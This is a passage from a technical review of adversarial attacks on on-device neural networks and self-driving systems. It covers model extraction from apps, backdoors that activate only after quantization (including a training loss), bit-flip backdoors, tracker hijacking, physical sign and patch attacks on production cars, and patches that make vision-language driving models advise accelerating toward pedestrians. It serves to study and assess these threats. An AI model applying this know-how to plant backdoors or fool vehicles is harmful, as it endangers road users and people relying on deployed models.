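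An attacker can do this work on a PC, because the resulting images usually work on the phone too. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati altered images on a PC to fool three ImageNet networks, then classified them on the phone using two frameworks for running networks on mobile devices, Google's TensorFlow Lite and Facebook's PyTorch Mobile. In most cases, the attacks succeeded about as often on the phone as on the PC, and neither framework was consistently harder to fool. In TensorFlow Lite, with ε at 0.005 (slightly more than 1/255), the one-step attack fooled MobileNetV2 on 77% of images and the larger InceptionV3 on 56%.

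Quantizing the networks to 8 bits made every attack less successful, by a median of 3.6% for the one-step attack, 2.4% for the ten-step attack and 23.8% for the Boundary attack. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati therefore recommend quantization as a low-overhead defence. But they apparently made the images with the full-precision networks, so they measured how well the attacks transfer to an 8-bit copy. As in Costa and Pinto's tests, Boundary images transferred poorly because they barely cross the decision boundary, and an attacker could push them slightly further across it.

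### Why a public base model gives a head start

Many developers take a public network and train it further on their own task, a step called fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network keeps much of what the original learned, so the original makes a good surrogate. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that matched the models in ten Android apps to public ones. Its success rate was more than three times that of attacks that didn't use the matching public model. A later attack of the same kind, Smart App Attack, had a success rate of 71.7% on real apps.

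Smart App Attack extracts the model from an app and examines it to identify the public model it was built on. If encryption prevents that, the attacker has to rely on other clues, but companies often name the public model themselves. Google, for example, has named the open Gemma 4 models behind its newest Gemini Nano. Any carmaker that builds on NVIDIA's open Alpamayo model would give attackers a similar starting point.

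### Transfer between the compressed model and the original

The public model is usually full-precision, while the device runs a compressed version. A company may also ship a compressed model and keep the original on its servers. The attacker therefore needs to know whether adversarial examples transfer from either version to the other.

A linear classifier shows why adversarial examples often transfer between a compressed model and the original. Suppose its weights are 0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.01 and −0.01. Changing every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by 1.02ε. If pruning removes the last two weights, the same change still shifts the pruned classifier's score by 1.00ε. An attacker who has only the pruned version would leave the last two inputs alone and would also shift the original's score by 1.00ε. Quantization behaves similarly, because rounding to the nearest value changes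 the size of a weight but never reverses its sign.

Deep networks are less predictable, so Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, tested two small ones, with 431,000 and 1.3 million parameters, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They pruned or quantized each network and retrained it. They attacked the compressed version directly, and also tested whether adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the compressed one, and vice versa.

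Adversarial examples transferred in both directions between the original and compressed networks. Above 8 bits, precision made almost no difference to transfer. At 4 bits, transfer became slightly harder, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to clipping. Their 4-bit format could not represent large values, so many weights and activations were set to the same limit and lost the order they had in the original network.

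Heavy pruning made the pruned network harder to attack with gradient-based examples from the original. Its effect on attacks in the opposite direction is less clear. A review draft of the paper states in one place that heavy pruning makes it easier to attack the original from the pruned network, and in another that these attacks work less well. But it consistently reports that examples from heavily pruned networks still fool the original.

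These results mean that compression does little to stop an attack developed on one of a company's products from working on another. If a camera maker derives a cheap indoor camera and an expensive security system from the same network, an attacker can buy the camera and use it to prepare an attack on the security system. Zhao and colleagues compare this to Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used security software that forced the owners of many unrelated systems to install fixes. The comparison is reasonable for altered image files, but a printed pattern also has to work despite differences in cameras, distance and lighting.

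### When the attacker cannot read the weights

Even if a company protects its weights well, an attacker can still use the app to run the network. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeMistify, a tool that automatically finds and runs the part of an app that calls the model. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Another method records a network's inputs and outputs inside an app, trains a substitute on them and attacks the substitute. In ten real apps, this method succeeded 66.6% of the time on average.

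Language models are harder to imitate because the range of possible questions and answers is so large. *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an attacker could learn from a quantized language model with only 1,000 queries. To avoid wasting queries on near-duplicates, the attacker groups a large set of instructions into 100 clusters by meaning, then has a language model write a few representative queries for each cluster. The attacker then trains a smaller student model on the answers, much as in distillation.

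The 1.7-billion-parameter student improved from 81.40 to 84.35 on BERT-F1, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to a reference answer. The 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 84.22. The gap that the student seems to have closed completely was less than three points to begin with. The teacher's own score is far below 100, so the test evidently compares answers with a fixed reference rather than measuring how closely the student copies the teacher.

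The benefit of choosing queries carefully is also uncertain. Ding and colleagues give two scores for a student trained on ordinary queries, 83.75 and 77.97, so the benefit is either 0.6 or 6.4 points. They queried the models through an online interface rather than on a phone, recovered no weights, and did not test whether the student could be used as a surrogate for attacks. The experiment does support their narrower conclusion that quantization alone does not stop someone from training on a model's answers.

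An attacker can also learn about a hidden network through side channels, which are physical effects of a computer's activity, such as timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. In one experiment that Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarize, the time each operation took on a mobile graphics processor was enough to identify the network's architecture with 97% to 100% accuracy. Knowing the architecture helps the attacker choose a similar surrogate, though it does not reveal the weights.

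These attacks often require access that ordinary attackers lack, such as software running on the same chip or measuring equipment beside it. An attacker who owns the device can arrange this, but still needs expertise to get useful results. Copying an unencrypted model from a downloaded app requires far less access and expertise. Nayan and colleagues list 14 side-channel attacks on neural networks. Only three had public code, and the team could reproduce only two of those. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* also reports practical limitations and confirms them in experiments on a commercial AI chip. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in another survey titled *SoK*, found that many attacks on phone models rely on strong assumptions about how developers deploy them.

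### Backdoors that appear after quantization

Some attackers change the model rather than the input. An attacker can extract a model from an app, add a backdoor, and repackage the app. A backdoor is hidden behavior that a particular pattern, called the trigger, activates. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that a method for this attack, called DeepPayload, worked on 54 of 116 apps. The attacker then has to persuade people to install the altered version, which is most plausible where they use unofficial app stores.

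Attackers can also exploit compression before the model reaches the device. Developers often inspect a model at full precision and quantize it afterward, so they can miss a backdoor that works only in the quantized version. In the 4-bit scheme from the first section, every weight between about 0.200 and 0.333 becomes 0.267, so an attacker can move a full-precision weight anywhere in that range without changing the quantized network. With millions of weights to adjust, the attacker can make the full-precision version ignore the trigger while the quantized version responds to it.

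Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, give a typical training loss for such an attack:

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + α ℓ(f(xₜ), y) + β ℓ(f_Q(xₜ), yₜ)

Here ℓ measures classification error, f is the full-precision network and f_Q is the quantized one. The first term trains the network to classify an ordinary image x correctly. The second term does the same for xₜ, the image with the trigger added, so anyone inspecting the network at full precision finds nothing wrong. The third trains the quantized network to give the attacker's chosen answer, yₜ, whenever the trigger is present. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

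When Chen and colleagues tested an attack of this kind at 4 bits, the trigger worked on 99.6% of images, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.7% to 86.8%, which a developer might notice. The attacker must also supply the trained network and predict how the developer will quantize it, because a small change in the quantization method can disable the backdoor. Someone who publishes a model for others to download could supply the network but might not predict the method correctly.

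Chen and colleagues' attack, QURA, tampers with the quantization software and leaves the full-precision network unchanged. It rounds some weights away from the nearest available value, so at 4 bits it could turn a weight of 0.30 into 0.400 instead of 0.267. QURA estimates how each rounding choice affects the network's response to the trigger and its ordinary accuracy, then rounds some weights to strengthen that response and the rest to preserve accuracy. The effect builds up from layer to layer.

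The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a trigger of 6 × 6 pixels. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Bits | Accuracy, normal rounding | Accuracy, QURA | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 35.1 |
| VGG-16 | 4 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | 8 | 91.1 | 90.5 | 61.3 |
| ViT | 4 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| ViT | 8 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 99.2 |

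At 4 bits, accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, so testing the quantized network on them would not reveal the backdoor. The attack was weaker at 8 bits for two of the three networks. The available values are much closer together at 8 bits, so rounding the wrong way changes each weight less. With 200 classes instead of ten, the 8-bit ResNet-18 responded to the trigger on 95% of images, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 53% to 20%.

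An attacker using QURA must control the code that quantizes the model, either in a shared software library or at a company that offers quantization as a service. Attackers have compromised software libraries before. Chen and colleagues cite one case in Python that affected more than 170,000 users, but they cite no real case of someone tampering with quantization. In their image tests, they added the trigger digitally, so it is unclear how well it would work through a camera.

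### Flipped memory bits

An attacker may also be able to change the weights while the network is running. In a technique called Rowhammer, a program accesses some memory cells so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighboring cells, including cells the program has no permission to change.

Huang, Li and colleagues argue in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that quantization makes bit flips more dangerous, because each bit of a 4-bit weight has a large effect on its value. For example, a weight of 0.267 is stored as the integer 2, or 0010 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 1010, which stands for −6, so the weight becomes −0.8. In a 32-bit weight, by contrast, flipping most of the 23 bits that store the digits has almost no effect.

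That comparison leaves out the eight bits that set a 32-bit number's scale. Flipping the most significant of these would turn 0.267 into about 9 × 10³⁷, and that one change could ruin the network's output. No flip can push a 4-bit weight outside its limited range. A random flip is more likely to matter at 4 bits, but the worst possible flip is far more damaging at 32 bits. Huang and colleagues' argument does not establish which version is easier for a deliberate attacker to break.

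Chen and colleagues' experiments show how few weights an attacker needs to change. They tested TBT, an attack that flips bits to plant a backdoor in a running network, on CIFAR-10 at 4 bits. With 150 weights changed, the trigger worked on 88.2% of images, but ordinary accuracy fell from 93.3% to 12.8%, close to random guessing among ten classes. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so 150 would be roughly one in 75,000. When the attack could change 512 weights, the trigger worked on 92.6% of images and ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.7%, presumably because the attack could spread the changes more carefully.

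Those experiments ran on a desktop graphics card, and the same attack on someone else's phone or car would be much harder. The attacker would need to run a program on the victim's device and know where the important weights are in memory, and those weights would have to be in cells that Rowhammer can flip. Owning an identical device helps the attacker choose the weights, but the vulnerable cells can differ between memory chips.

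## Can a fooled camera network make a car drive dangerously?

A network's mistake passes through several other pieces of software before it can affect a car's brakes or steering. Researchers therefore distinguish component-level effects, which are errors in one network's output, from system-level effects, which are changes in what the whole vehicle does. For example, missing a stop sign in one video frame is a component-level effect, while driving past the stop line is a system-level effect. Most studies of adversarial examples measure only component-level effects. The few that also measure system-level effects suggest that making a car stop for no reason is usually easier than hiding something from it.

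### How an error can die out

Many driving systems process camera images in four stages. A detector draws a box around each object it finds in a frame. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame and estimates how each object is moving. A planner uses the tracked objects to choose a path and speed, and a controller turns that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

An error in the detector can disappear at any later stage. The tracker ignores objects that appear only briefly and fills in short gaps. The planner may have a map or GPS route that contradicts the camera, and the controller may smooth out a sudden change.

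Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the two settings that control a typical tracker. The tracker accepts a new object once the detector has found it in H consecutive frames, and drops an object once the detector has missed it in R consecutive frames. For a camera running at 30 frames per second, one published recommendation is H = 6 and R = 60.

Suppose an altered stop sign makes a detector miss the sign in 70% of frames, at random. The car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), needs 15 meters to stop, and could first detect the sign from 45 meters away. That leaves 30 meters to find the sign, or about 67 frames at 30 frames per second. If the tracker needs three detections in a row, any three consecutive frames have a 2.7% (0.3³) chance of confirming the sign. Over 67 frames, the chance of at least one such run is about 73%. If the tracker drops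 a confirmed sign only after 60 misses in a row (R = 60), it is very unlikely to lose the sign, because the chance of 60 straight misses is less than one in a billion. The attack therefore hides the sign on only about 27% of approaches, even though it works on 70% of frames.

The answer depends heavily on how the tracker confirms a sign. If it needed three detections in total rather than in a row, the attack would almost never work. If it needed six in a row, the car would confirm the sign in time on only about 3% of approaches. A stricter tracker filters out more false objects, but it also makes real ones easier to hide.

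Hiding an object is much harder once the tracker is following it. The attack then has to work on 60 frames in a row, and even an attack with a 98% chance of working on each frame would do that only 30% of the time.

An attacker who exploits the tracker needs far fewer frames. In an attack Jia and colleagues call tracker hijacking, a patch makes the detector lose the box around a car and report a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the new box to the same car and calculates that the car is moving sideways. When the detector recovers, the real car may be too far from its predicted position to match, so the tracker treats it as a new object. With the recommended settings, the tracker then misses the real car for 0.2 seconds and can keep the false track for two seconds. For example, a parked car could seem to pull into the road and trigger an emergency stop.

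The team tested the hijacking attack on 20 clips of recorded driving. It took two or three frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only removed the box. The tests covered the detector and tracker but not the planner or controller, so they do not show how a car would have responded.

### Fooling the detector at the right distance

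In the example above, misses were random, but in practice they depend on distance. A car whose detector misses a sign at 40 meters but finds it at 20 may still have enough room to stop.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how much fooling a detector affects a car's driving. They printed full-size stop signs carrying three published attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE) and filmed them from the road at distances of 45 to 4 meters. They ran four detectors on the videos and measured how often each one found the sign in each stretch of road. They then drove a simulated car toward a stop sign and deleted detections at random to match those rates. The car used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

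At 25 to 35 mph, none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line in any test where it stopped properly for an ordinary sign. Yet the most effective attack, RP₂, made the detector it targeted miss the sign 71% of the time, averaged over all distances.

The miss rates by distance explain this result. The table gives the percentage of frames in which YOLO v2, an older detector, missed the sign. The last row is for the team's redesigned version of the attack.

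| Sign | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–45 m | Average, 4–45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 28.7 | 68.7 | 100 | 100 | 66.4 |
| RP₂, original | 10.0 | 23.8 | 65.4 | 99.9 | 100 | 71.2 |
| RP₂, redesigned | 65.8 | 88.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.8 |

YOLO v2 could not detect even an ordinary sign beyond 20 meters, so most of the attack's apparent success came from distances at which the detector would have missed the sign anyway. Between 10 and 20 meters, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. At 25 mph the car needs about 10 meters to stop, so it still had time to brake.

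Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks around what the car's camera records. A sign of width L at distance D appears fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At a steady speed, the camera takes the same number of frames in every meter, so the number of frames at each apparent width s is proportional to 1/s². Most frames therefore show a small, distant sign. Earlier attacks weighted every size equally, so they overemphasized close-up views. The redesign weights each size by how often it appears in the frames and leaves out views from inside the braking distance, because a detection there comes too late to matter.

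After the team printed and filmed the new signs, the car crossed the stop line in about 70% of runs on average. Against a newer detector, YOLO v5, the redesigned FTE attack caused violations in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. A faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where the attack works better. The average miss rate for this attack was 62%, lower than the 71% for the original RP₂ attack, yet RP₂ caused no violations.

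The older attacks were sometimes dangerous too. When the team tried gentler braking and different tracker settings at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused violations in up to half of runs. In a separate test, they simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern. The car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one.

### Traffic signs and production cars

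Production cars are harder to study because researchers usually cannot see the network or its raw output. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman attacked the sign-recognition system of a real car on a closed track. They used their own networks as surrogates for the car's to design altered speed-limit signs meant to make the system read a different speed.

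The team screened about 1,500 candidate signs before printing any. They displayed the signs on a television, photographed them from several positions and ran the photographs through a network that they had not used to make the signs. They kept about 100 that fooled this network from more than 90% of the positions, and printed some of them. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap at speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. Some made the system report the wrong speed limit, while others froze it for about a minute. Because the printed signs had all passed the screening, unscreened candidates would probably have a lower success rate.

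*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes a broader test on four cars. The cars came from a list of five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The researchers did not reveal which four they tested or which result belonged to which car.

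The team tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs using their own reproductions of the RP₂, SIB and FTE attacks. They prepared each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, giving six setups per sign-recognition function. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

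| Car and sign | Setups that hid the sign | Sign still in memory after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two setups, RP₂ prepared on Faster R-CNN and SIB prepared on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from Car 2 on all three runs. The other 28 setups never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.7%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when the attacks were transferred to other networks. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and its designers had also fooled an unnamed production car, but it failed against all four cars here.

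The two successes show that a published attack can reliably defeat a feature in a car on sale. RP₂ did better against Car 2 than its original transfer rate of 18.9% would suggest. But an attacker who does not know which car will pass has little reason to expect the same result. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by the five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four.

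The Harman test and this one also defined success differently. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the car did not react to the altered sign, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues wanted the car to miss the sign. The higher success rate in 2019 is therefore not evidence that cars have become harder to fool.

### How sign memory affects an attack

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. The team parked each car, showed it a normal sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking usually keeps a hidden object in memory for less than three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it, however long that took.

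This makes hiding a sign harder, because one successful detection is enough for the car to store it. It also makes faking a sign easier, because the fake has to work only once. Wang, Xie and colleagues express this by dividing the approach into stretches that each last as long as the car needs to store a sign. If an attack has the same chance x of working in every stretch, their formulas reduce to:

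chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

m = d / (vt)

Here m is the number of stretches, d is the distance over which the detector can find the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to store a sign. With x = 50% and five stretches, the attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of faking one.

The team applied the full formulas to detection rates they had measured outdoors. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, RP₂ hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames, but the estimated chance of hiding it from a car with sign memory was only 6.6%. SIB was about three times as good at hiding a sign as at faking one in individual frames, but with memory included, its estimated success was 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking.

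The formulas treat each stretch as independent. If an attack that works in one stretch tends to work in the next, hiding a sign is easier than these estimates suggest, and faking one is harder.

The parking-garage results are also harder to apply to a road because speed matters. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 meters and needs one second to store it. At 5 mph, the approach contains about 13 one-second stretches, and an attack with a 70% chance of working in each has less than a 1% chance of hiding the sign throughout. At 30 mph, there are about two stretches, and the chance rises to 45%. Driving slowly was a sensible precaution, but it may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic.

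Sign memory also cannot explain all the results. Car 1 had no lasting memory for stop signs, yet every attack on it failed. Both successful setups were against Car 2, which did have a lasting memory for them. Differences between the cars' networks and the surrogates probably matter at least as much as sign memory.

Altering what a sign appears to say, as the Harman team did, is a different case. The attack has to work while the sign is still far away if the car keeps its first reading, or close up if a later reading replaces it. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

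*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a later study by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti but that a network classifies as stop or speed-limit signs. An attacker could put such a pattern on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle, without touching a real sign. Across different sign types and positions, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the sign-recognition systems of production cars from two leading brands. In a driving simulator, it caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run, while earlier methods caused none.

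The gap between 97% for faking signs and 6.7% for hiding them is what we would expect from sign memory. But the comparison is not controlled, because Ma and colleagues also used a newer and stronger kind of attack.

### Stopping a car and steering it

Some driving systems have a network that outputs a path or driving commands directly, rather than a list of objects. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three of these systems, called TCP, NEAT and Rails. All three were entries in the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in the CARLA simulator, and used cameras but not lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The attacker knew the network's weights but could not change the GPS signal or any other software.

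A patch on the road made all three systems stop the car and fail to complete the route. Random noise in the same place did not stop TCP, nor did a patch that the team optimized without allowing for changes in color and lighting. The team switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch because simulated daylight washed out its colors. A printed patch in real sunlight might therefore be less effective.

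Making the car steer wrongly was much harder. The team tried to push TCP into the opposite lane on a straight road, and to make TCP and NEAT miss a right turn. The patches changed the path the networks predicted, but the cars kept to their routes. Both systems compare the predicted path with the next GPS point, and steer toward that point if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues turned off this rule in TCP, the attack pushed the car out of its lane. The attack still failed against NEAT, probably because of how NEAT's controller converts a path into steering commands. According to the team's analysis, the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

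The GPS rule checks the car's direction but not whether it has a good reason to stop, which is probably why the stopping attacks succeeded. An unnecessary stop could cause a crash if another car is close behind. These systems date from 2021 and 2022, and newer models that reason in text may have different safeguards.

Steering attacks can work against other designs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites an earlier study by Sato and colleagues, in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centering system leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react.

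Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks on small research robots and published the results in March 2026. Their detailed results come from the Yahboom X3, a wheeled robot with an NVIDIA Jetson computer. The robot followed a track at 1 to 2 m/s, using a ResNet-18 network to predict the point to steer toward from images of the road. Each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack, and the team repeated each attack ten times. The table shows how far the steering command moved from its normal average, in the robot's own units, and how the attack affected the computer.

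| Attack | Steering change | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 0.272 | +24% | −21% |
| PGD, ten steps | 0.419 | +3,360% | −69% |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.274 | −7% | +4% |
| Direct change to the network's output | 0.723 | +2% | −0.3% |

An outsider could use only the projector attack. For the others, the attacker must already have broken into the robot's software, and someone with that access could simply change the network's output, the attack that affected the steering most. The two gradient attacks ran on the robot's own computer, so PGD slowed the whole system down.

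The gradient attacks also used an unusually large perturbation budget, equivalent to about 57/255, or seven times the common 8/255. PGD started from random noise within that budget, but its ten steps together could move each value by only a tenth of the budget. The large steering change may therefore have come more from strong noise and a slow computer than from a well-aimed attack.

The projector result is more relevant to real roads because the false lane lines changed the steering about as much as the one-step digital attack did. But the team did not measure whether the robot left its lane or hit anything, and a slow robot with one camera has few of a car's safeguards.

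### Patterns that change an obstacle's apparent distance

An attacker may be able to leave an object visible and change how far away it seems. Some cars, drones and robots measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

Z = fB / p

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and p is the shift in pixels. For example, with f = 700 and B = 0.12 meters, an object 12 meters away shifts by 7 pixels.

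A repeating pattern makes it hard to find the same point in both images, because each stripe looks like the next. If the software matches the wrong stripe, the object seems to be 16.8 meters away at a measured shift of 5 pixels, or 9.3 meters away at 9 pixels.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed in *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026) that an attacker can control this error quite precisely. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, both of which can influence the match. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles seem up to 20 meters farther away or 12 meters closer. The attack needs no gradients or surrogate model.

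The team tested two traditional matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo images with lidar, and a second commercial camera, the Intel RealSense D435. The neural networks had a weakness similar to that of the traditional algorithms, so replacing a traditional algorithm with a neural network does not solve the problem.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the driving system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. A half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in what Bhupathiraju and colleagues describe as a popular autonomous driving framework. They used a real vehicle at a controlled test site, and showed in the CARLA simulator that the attack is feasible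 at speeds up to 40 km/h, at which a car travels 5.6 meters in half a second.

This is stronger evidence of a system-level effect than a fooled detector, because the error led to a braking decision. Making an obstacle seem farther away could be even more dangerous, since a car that judged a stopped vehicle to be 35 meters away instead of 15 would start braking too late. The braking demonstration does not show whether other sensors or safety checks would prevent the late braking.

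The same problem can arise without an attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects also form repeating patterns. Manufacturers therefore have a safety reason to fix it even if deliberate attacks are rare.

### Have attackers done this on public roads?

None of these studies reports a malicious attack of this kind on a public road. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because a missed sign or a sudden stop would look much like an ordinary fault unless someone found the pattern and examined the car's records.

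The Harman, NDSS and fake-sign tests on production cars measured which signs the cars recognized, not whether the cars then drove differently. In many cars, sign recognition only informs a driver, who can still see the real sign. The changes in driving occurred in simulators, small robots and the vehicle at the Florida test site. Researchers have not yet shown how often an altered sign would make a production car that acts on its own sign readings brake, speed up or miss a stop.

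## Are large end-to-end driving models harder to attack?

End-to-end driving models turn camera images directly into a path or driving commands. They range from small networks such as TCP to large vision-language-action models such as Alpamayo. Related vision-language models describe the scene and recommend an action in text. Researchers have made models of every size choose dangerous actions in simulation. The few comparisons between large and small models show little difference in how easily attacks succeed.

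### Why the outcome could go either way

In a modular system, with a separate detector, tracker and planner, a later stage can filter out an error from an earlier one. An end-to-end model has fewer separate checks between the camera and the steering. An attacker who knows the weights can also target the planned path directly, using its gradient to find an input change that moves the path, for example, two meters to the left, instead of hiding a sign and hoping that the planner reacts. Many large models also reuse a public image encoder, the part that turns images into tokens, and an attacker can use the public version as a surrogate.

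A large model may be harder to attack because it has more information to work with. It may use several cameras, several moments in time and a navigation instruction, so it could infer from other cars' braking that someone is crossing the road. It has usually learned from more data, too. If it outputs its reasoning as text, other software could compare the text with the planned path and intervene when the text describes a stop but the path has the car speeding up.

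These advantages help only if the extra information is independent of the attacked image. An end-to-end model processes all its inputs through the same network, so changing part of one image can affect how the network uses everything else.

### Patches on roadside advertisements

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three open vision-language models that connect vision and language differently, using the CARLA simulator. In Dolphins, the language model draws on the image features throughout. OmniDrive uses a small network to convert the features into tokens. LeapVAD first lists critical objects, such as pedestrians, and then decides what to do about them.

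In one scenario, the car approaches a pedestrian on a crosswalk at 30 km/h, and the patch fills a one-meter-square advertisement on a bus shelter. The attacker wants the model to recommend accelerating. In the other, the car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and the attacker uses a patch on a billboard to try to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier.

The attack was black-box. It made small random changes to the patch, queried the model with each version, and adjusted the patch toward the versions that produced answers closest to the unsafe recommendation. This took about 6,000 queries per patch. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the models gave the unsafe recommendation, and the percentage in which their descriptions mentioned the pedestrian or barrier without and with the patch.

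| Model | Unsafe advice, crosswalk | Unsafe advice, highway | Pedestrian mentioned | Barrier mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1 | 79.2 | 92.3 → 21.2 | 88.5 → 47.9 |
| OmniDrive | 71.8 | 75.6 | 89.7 → 34.8 | 91.2 → 58.3 |
| LeapVAD | 68.4 | 81.7 | 94.6 → 48.2 | 87.4 → 52.1 |

Without a patch, the models gave unsafe advice in 4% to 6% of frames. No architecture was clearly safer. LeapVAD did best at the crosswalk and worst on the highway, and the attack's overall success rates of 73.5% to 76.0% differ by about as much as their margins of error.

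LeapVAD's output mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of attacked frames and recommended accelerating in 68%, so in at least 16% of frames it recommended accelerating despite mentioning the pedestrian. However, the team counted mentions by searching for keywords, so "no pedestrians ahead" may have counted as a mention.

The unsafe advice typically lasted six to eight frames in a row, sampled half a second apart. A filter that waits for several frames to agree might remove a brief detection error, but it would not remove this advice. The highway figures are hard to reconcile with the setup, though. At 85 km/h, the car passes the billboard 3.4 seconds after it comes into view, which allows about seven samples, yet LeapVAD's unsafe advice lasted 7.8 frames on average.

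The study measured text recommendations, not crashes. It did not include a modular system for comparison, or an ordinary advertisement or random pattern as a control, so it shows that these models are vulnerable but not whether they are more vulnerable than other designs.

### Does a patch made for one model fool another?

An attacker beside a road does not know which model the next car uses. In a companion study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) made a separate patch for each of the three models and tested it on the other two. The table shows the percentage of unsafe recommendations at the crosswalk.

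| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

On the highway, transferred patches succeeded 62% to 74% of the time. The paper's headline transfer rates of 73% to 91% are higher because they are ratios:

transfer rate = success on the new model / success on the model the patch was made for

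By this formula, the rate from LeapVAD to OmniDrive at the crosswalk should be 72.1/71.7, or 1.01, but the paper gives 0.85. The patch made for LeapVAD worked slightly better on OmniDrive.

Fernandez and colleagues attribute 77% to 82% of the vulnerability to the image encoders and conclude that patches transfer best between Dolphins and LeapVAD, whose encoders are more alike. The table does not support the conclusion about transfer well. LeapVAD's patch worked better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins, and OmniDrive's patch worked better on LeapVAD than Dolphins' patch did. OmniDrive's result with its own patch also rose from 71.8% in the first study to 84.4% in this one, in the same scenario, so small differences between models may not be reliable. In every cell of the table, though, a patch made for one of these models usually fooled the others.

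### Large models compared with smaller ones

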